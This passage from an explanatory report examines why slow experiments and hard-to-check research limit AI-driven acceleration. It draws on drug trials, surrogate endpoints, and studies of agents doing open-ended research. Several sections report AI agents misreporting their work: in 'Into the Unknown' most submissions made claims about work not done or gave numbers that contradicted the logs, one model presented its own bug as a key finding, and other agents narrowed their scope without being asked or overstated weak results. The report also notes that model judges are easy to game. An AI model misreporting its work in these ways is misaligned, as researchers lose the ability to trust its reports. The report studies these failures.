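| Phase III | Does it work in a large group of patients? | One to four years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | About a year | 92% |

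Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7 percent chance that a drug entering phase I will reach the market. For drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, reports a median of about eight years from the start of phase I to the first approval.

### How much of the wait is avoidable

Some of this time produces no information. Marty Makary, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that 45 percent of the time between a phase I trial and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) also quotes the agency's chief AI officer, who hopes to cut trial time by 20 to 40 percent.

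The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, found that gaps between trials took up 17 months of a typical program in 2024, or about 16 percent of the 8.9 years that clinical development lasted. Makary's figure is nearly three times as high, probably because it also covers paperwork during the trials.

By Amdahl's law, removing all the dead time Makary estimates would make development about 1.8 times as fast, while removing only the gaps between trials would make it about 1.2 times as fast. But IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025, and that the whole process lengthened to 10 years.

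The FDA has begun two trials, of an AstraZeneca lymphoma drug and an Amgen lung cancer drug, in which it sees results as they arrive instead of waiting for the company's analysis. The agency hopes this will eventually let one phase continue into the next without a pause. AI could help with the reporting and analysis, but each patient still has to take the drug for as long as the trial requires.

Changes in trial design can save more time. Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib went from its first patient to approval in about 2.8 years, according to Smith and colleagues. Amgen expanded its phase I trial as soon as the drug showed promise, and the FDA approved it because tumors shrank in about 36 percent of patients. Amgen still had to run trials after approval to confirm the benefit. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* lists other options,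 including requiring one large trial instead of two and accepting earlier endpoints for diseases that progress slowly.

### An AI-discovered drug

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug's developers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months.

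*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that Insilico's drug entered phase I in 2022, about 30 months after software identified its target. *AI in Drug Discovery* estimates that getting from target to phase I usually takes three to six years, so Insilico saved between six months and three and a half years. One phase I trial tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

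*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, in which 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. The results, published in 2025, showed an average rise of 98.4 milliliters at the highest daily dose and an average fall of 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

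The trial's result is encouraging but weak evidence. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a single patient whose capacity changed by 500 milliliters would move the group's average by about 28 milliliters. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

On September 9, 2026, roughly four years after phase I began, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in its phase III trial had taken rentosertib. CFi.CN's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026) reports that patients will take the drug daily for 52 weeks. If enrollment takes 16.3 months, as was typical in 2025, the last patient will finish in early 2029. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

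### How AI-discovered drugs fare by phase

AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase I but no better than usual in phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* summarizes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 molecules passed phase I. A more recent comparison, in Roland's (2026) *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, covers small and young drug companies over the latest three years.

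| Group | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules, to the end of 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 40%, from a smaller sample | Not reported |
| AI-enabled programs, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar programs without AI | Too few to analyze |
| All programs, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% |

With only 24 molecules, the true phase I rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 percent. Roland describes the newer group as relatively small but doesn't give its size. The 40 percent in phase II is higher than Norstella's 28 percent but about the same as other historical estimates.

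*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the pattern to what each phase tests. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

The phase I results may also reflect the choice of projects rather than the benefits of AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's comparison matched companies by type and size, which doesn't rule this out.

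Even if the gain is real, it has a limited effect on the whole process. Raising the phase I success rate from 47 to 75 percent, with the other rates unchanged, would increase a drug's chance of approval from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. More drugs would also enter phase II, where most would fail after a longer and more expensive trial.

### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate endpoint is an early sign that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. Tumor shrinkage, for example, can stand in for survival. Using a surrogate can shorten a trial by years.

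It isn't enough that patients with a better surrogate usually live longer. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter requirement, that the surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A treatment's effect has two parts:

effect on outcome = effect through the surrogate + effect by all other routes

A surrogate meets Prentice's requirement if the second part is zero. In that case, if a patient's surrogate result is known, also knowing which treatment they received does not improve the prediction of the outcome.

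Biology alone can rarely rule out other ways a drug might affect the outcome, so researchers also compare past trials. If the drugs that lowered blood pressure most also prevented the most strokes, blood pressure is a reasonable surrogate for strokes when testing another drug of the same kind. But those past trials had to run long enough to count strokes, so researchers need slow trials before they can trust a surrogate that gives faster results. A drug with a new mechanism also may not follow the same pattern.

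### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is quickly fatal without treatment. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives, and a portable heart monitor could show within a day or so whether a drug was suppressing them.

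Researchers tested this reasoning in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats and gave 755 of them a drug, either flecainide or encainide, and the other 743 a placebo.

The researchers stopped this comparison in 1989, after following patients for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. A second trial tested another drug, ethmozine, which also suppressed extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this trial ended early in 1992 because of higher mortality.

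The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate outcome, but they also made dangerous rhythms more lethal. An agent that chose drugs by their effect on heart recordings would have ranked them highly. Faster cycles would have helped it find drugs that suppressed even more extra beats, but would not have shown it how many patients those drugs killed.

The result of a slow trial can also mislead if doctors apply it too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the flecainide warning from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

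### Agents that run psychology experiments

Some studies of people need only minutes of each person's time. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) connected a team of AI agents to Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for online studies. Four of the seven researchers work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system.

People supplied two ready-made browser tasks and a questionnaire. The tasks tested how precisely participants remembered what they had seen and how well they could rotate shapes in their minds, and the questionnaire asked how vivid their mental images were. The agents then carried out most of the project:

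1. They proposed hypotheses and searched the literature to see whether the ideas were new.
2. They calculated the number of participants and wrote down their predictions and planned analysis in advance.
3. They wrote the code that set up recruitment on Prolific.
4. After data collection, they analyzed the results and wrote a complete paper.

An ethics committee approved the study, a person launched it, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants. Of the 288 people who took part, 277 provided usable data. The agents produced three papers from this dataset. Each paper took about 17 hours, excluding data collection, and half of that time went to analysis. Computing cost about $114 per paper, while the participants received about $4,500 in total.

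None of the three papers found the relationship it tested for. In the first, people who remembered images more precisely were not reliably better at mental rotation. When the agents repeated the third study five times from the same question and data, their analyses differed but their broad conclusions agreed.

Expert reviewers praised the statistical methods and data checks but found serious mistakes. The agents misdescribed theories, claimed more novelty than the literature supported, and treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different places. Wehr and colleagues also found that early conceptual mistakes usually survived later rounds of checking.

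The third study was simply too small. The agents had calculated that it needed 566 participants, but it had 277. If they were aiming for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, that number gave them only about 50 percent. The study's failure to find a meaningful relationship is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The project shows that agents can complete the research loop once with human participants in days rather than months, if recruitment is quick. It doesn't show that they can repeat the loop, because nobody ran a second experiment based on the first. The method also suits only questions that people can answer through a browser in one sitting. Researchers who want to know whether a reading program for six-year-olds affects their exam results at 16 still have to wait ten years.

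### Questions with only one history

Researchers decide who gets which treatment in a trial or an online experiment, but they often can't in the field. An ecologist may be able to fertilize one lake and leave its neighbor alone, but the lakes already differ, each summer's weather happens only once, and nobody can restore the fertilized lake for a second attempt.

Historians and economists usually have even less control. To find out whether a new law caused a recession, an economist would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the law, which no one can observe. Researchers running a drug trial can use a randomly chosen control group to estimate what would have happened without the drug, but an economist studying a whole country has no such group.

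Sometimes events provide a substitute for a trial. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow compared houses that were in the same districts but got their water from two different companies. One company took its water from a part of the Thames polluted with sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. The comparison was convincing because otherwise similar neighbors often had different suppliers, which Snow could not have arranged.

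When chance hasn't decided who was affected, researchers compare the case with others that resemble it. If a country with a new law had a worse recession than 19 similar countries, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. More computing can't strengthen this evidence, because there are no more similar countries to compare.

An agent could try a thousand ways of choosing and weighting the comparison countries in an afternoon. All of these attempts would use the same few histories, so reporting only the most striking result would make a false finding more likely to pass. A computation could settle where the NIST curves came from, but for most historical questions new evidence has to come from archives, excavations or a similar event in the future.

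## How agents perform on research that no automatic check can score

Research that runs entirely on a computer can also lack an automatic check. An agent can train a small model in five minutes and measure its loss, but no program can determine whether the question was worth asking or whether the experiment answers it. If agents do badly on such projects, slow experiments can't be the main reason.

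### Time horizons

METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks and uses the time people need as a measure of difficulty. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. The usual analysis assumes a steady relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of a task's length. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

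chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80 percent gives *t* = *h*/4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours therefore has an 80 percent horizon of two hours.

METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

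The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which sometimes come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

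Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a steady relationship between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

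### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update includes tasks that test judgment, one of which asked models to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. A good evaluation needs tasks that measure an ability people care about and a scoring method that an agent can't easily cheat. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This result doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful, and a researcher might still borrow an idea from a design that fails as a whole.

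In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is probably much quicker than designing an evaluation, so the length of the work is unlikely to explain that result.

An earlier test found the same contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

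Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

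The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work with less clearly defined goals. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length too low, so 22 percent of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It could probably have caught the mistake by reading a few of the empty replies.

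Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index does not reflect this large difference in how well they do Epoch's work.

### Whole research projects

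Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a machine learning paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

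The team did this with two papers. For each one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
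| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, whereas the older agent in ResearchGym often failed to get its experiments working. The agents also proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings.

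More time or money would probably not have helped. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, though their papers fell short of the standard they had set themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

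Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing a better experiment. Detecting a problem speeds up research only if the agent can work out what to do next, and a verdict on a whole paper gives far less guidance than an error message that points to a line of code.

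*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested agents on computational research in the natural sciences. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, on topics ranging from quantum computing to materials science. About half of the projects had no single score to improve. In one of these, the agent had to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so it had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

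Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions that its follow-up had to meet. It had internet access and no time limit. If it stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times and asked it to review its work. Another AI agent then graded each submission on three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper reports only work that took place, and its numbers match the logs.
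- Completeness: the paper and code contain everything a grader needs.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none met all three conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity test. The most common problems were claims about work the agent had not done, mismatches between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

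The agents could have caught many of these errors by comparing their papers with their own logs, and their instructions stated that graders would make this comparison. Lee and colleagues found that agents were lenient when checking their own work, rarely abandoned a failing approach and often reduced the scope of the project without being asked.

An agent with an 18 percent chance of meeting every condition would fail all 15 projects about one time in 20, so the result doesn't show that today's best agent never succeeds. The grading is also strict. A paper with a 97 percent chance of satisfying each of 40 independent requirements would satisfy all of them only 30 percent of the time. But most submissions failed because they made false or unsupported claims, which would disqualify a paper under a looser standard too.

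### Acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies report much faster progress than these studies suggest. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same reasoning, METR's range implies a speedup from AI alone of about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

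Outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that agents have good research judgment. By Amdahl's law, eliminating 41 percent of the time research takes would make it 1.7 times as fast. Agents could do this through programming and routine experiments alone, while people still chose the questions and interpreted the results.

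OpenAI's data fit that division of labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, although a short plan can still matter a great deal. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

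OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the results are least informative about the work that is hardest to check. OpenAI also cautions that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures suggest, partly because computing power is limited.

A second set of figures followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The horizons in this table come from fitting the formula above to each month's two shares, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

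| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's original chart, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task but may not have become much more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent horizons are rough estimates because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them.

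In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the companies' data to argue that popular forecasts are badly wrong. Naam estimated METR horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with the horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

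Naam discusses three objections, including that the index of benchmark scores may be a poor basis for estimating METR's horizons, and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead. Anthropic's possible lead matters less for the 33-fold gap, because that gap is between estimates for the same models.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15 percent of researchers' requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, it can't reach 80 percent. The 80 percent threshold therefore probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The 33-fold gap is still too large to come only from errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans, which could account for a factor of about 2.3.

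Automatic checks also do not fully explain the gap. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Engineers can test and time that code, while monitoring a run sometimes requires judging whether an odd result matters. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder.

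Spending on agents is also a poor guide to their research ability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, but this measures what goes into the research, not its results. Staff surveys have problems too. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to help show that its models couldn't automate research, but a review METR (2026) published in May found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

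Controlled experiments would be more convincing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A computer can time the program, so the pilot measures how much a newer model helps on checkable work. The same design could work for open-ended research if experts graded the results without knowing which model each person had used.

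### Other explanations for the gap

Agents might fail on open-ended work because they lack context. A researcher who asks a colleague to "rerun the ablation" can rely on months of shared knowledge, which an agent has to piece together from files. Missing context probably accounts for some of the human help that OpenAI's agents needed. It is a weaker explanation for the results of *Into the Unknown*, in which agents received the original paper, code, data and grading conditions, and for Epoch's test, in which Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart.

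People may also grade more strictly than software. In the trial described in the section on unit tests, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviews are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments suggesting that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

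Strict reviewing still can't explain most of the failures. AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, also never recommended acceptance. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would count as one under any standard.

Project length is harder to rule out as a cause of failure. The original papers in the shadow evaluations took months of work, and agents fail more often on long tasks even when a program can check the result. Extending the October curve from OpenAI's data to a project that would take a person 500 hours gives an agent about a 3 percent chance of completing it, so length alone would predict failure. Naam's benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours, with the same slope, would give about 37 percent. Both figures are extrapolations, because no study has tested projects anywhere near that long on both research that a program can check and research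 that it can't.

Agents may struggle with long projects partly because those projects require more judgment, in the form of decisions that no test can check. If a project depends on ten such decisions and the agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it gets all ten right 11 percent of the time. If it gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all ten right 60 percent of the time. A modest improvement in judgment could therefore cause a sudden rise in the number of successful projects, after a long period in which most attempts failed.

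Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents two sets of tasks that take people equally long, with an automatic check for only one set. METR's philosophy task is the closest current test to this, because it probably requires judgment but not much time.

### Does skill carry over?

Training with automatic checks has produced rapid progress in programming and mathematics. Much of the disagreement about the future of AI research is about whether the skills learned there carry over to work that can't be checked automatically.

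There are good reasons to expect some skills from checkable tasks to carry over to other research. A model that learns to debug programs also learns to notice contradictions and try another explanation, which helps in any research. Open-ended projects also include many checkable steps, and an agent that completes those more reliably can attempt more of the project. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI will probably outperform the best human research teams in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

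Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects performance on hard-to-check work to follow a separate curve, with a lower plateau than performance on checkable work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two. Their claim is weaker than Ord's because the gap could widen without a plateau. This would happen if, for example, ability on checkable tasks grew eightfold in a year while ability on open-ended tasks only doubled.

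Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had accelerated in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up where correctness is harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools, possibly because companies had not trained models for that setup. A program can score those problems too, so the gains in programming and mathematics may not have extended even to other work that can be checked automatically. But Epoch AI had little data from before progress sped up on the other measures, and could have missed an acceleration.

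Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work gave mixed results. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 65 percent in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, Anthropic's models improved quickly at work that people have to grade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both averaged 65 percent, so the newer model was apparently no better. How well gains carry over to this kind of work may depend on how a company trains its models, in which case a single curve for all of AI would be misleading.

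No evidence so far shows that agents' performance on open-ended research has plateaued. To detect a plateau, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same kind of open-ended project and grade the results the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which would begin such a comparison.

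### Rubrics and model judges

If skill at automatically checked tasks carries over poorly to open-ended work, developers could try to build checks for that work and train on them directly. The most common method is a rubric, a list of specific questions about what a good answer contains, which a language model uses to judge the work. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge checked narrow details, such as whether a number in the paper appeared in the logs, and did not have to decide whether the paper was good science.

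With a rubric, the judge graded each submission in an average of 28 minutes, while an expert may need days to review such a paper. But people still have to decide what counts as success. The scientists proposed each direction and its conditions, Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. A rubric written for one project is of little use for another, whereas a proof checker works on any theorem stated in its language.

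The conditions in a rubric are also necessary but not sufficient for good research, since a paper can meet them all and still be trivial or miss an explanation that nobody thought to ask about. Rubrics are therefore most reliable for questions of fact, such as whether an experiment took place, and least reliable for judging importance, which is hardest for agents.

The judge can also be biased. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and it was also the agent that most often passed the integrity test. They averaged its answers over four rounds, which reduces random errors but not a bias toward its own style of work. Hong found that models in Epoch's test favored their own output over better human work. Such a bias could affect how the agents rank in *Into the Unknown*, but it would be more likely to help a GPT-6 Astra submission pass than to explain why none did.

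Model judges seem better at finding faults than at confirming that work is good. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluations found many real problems, but the AI Scientist's reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. A developer can reasonably use a model's objections to send work back to an agent, but using its approval as a training reward is riskier because model judges are easy to game.

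Training on whole projects would be slow even with a perfect judge. The agents in *Into the Unknown* worked for an average of 14.4 hours on each submission. At that pace, the roughly 650 batches that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would take almost 13 months, even if all the agents in a batch worked at once. Grading would add only about two weeks.
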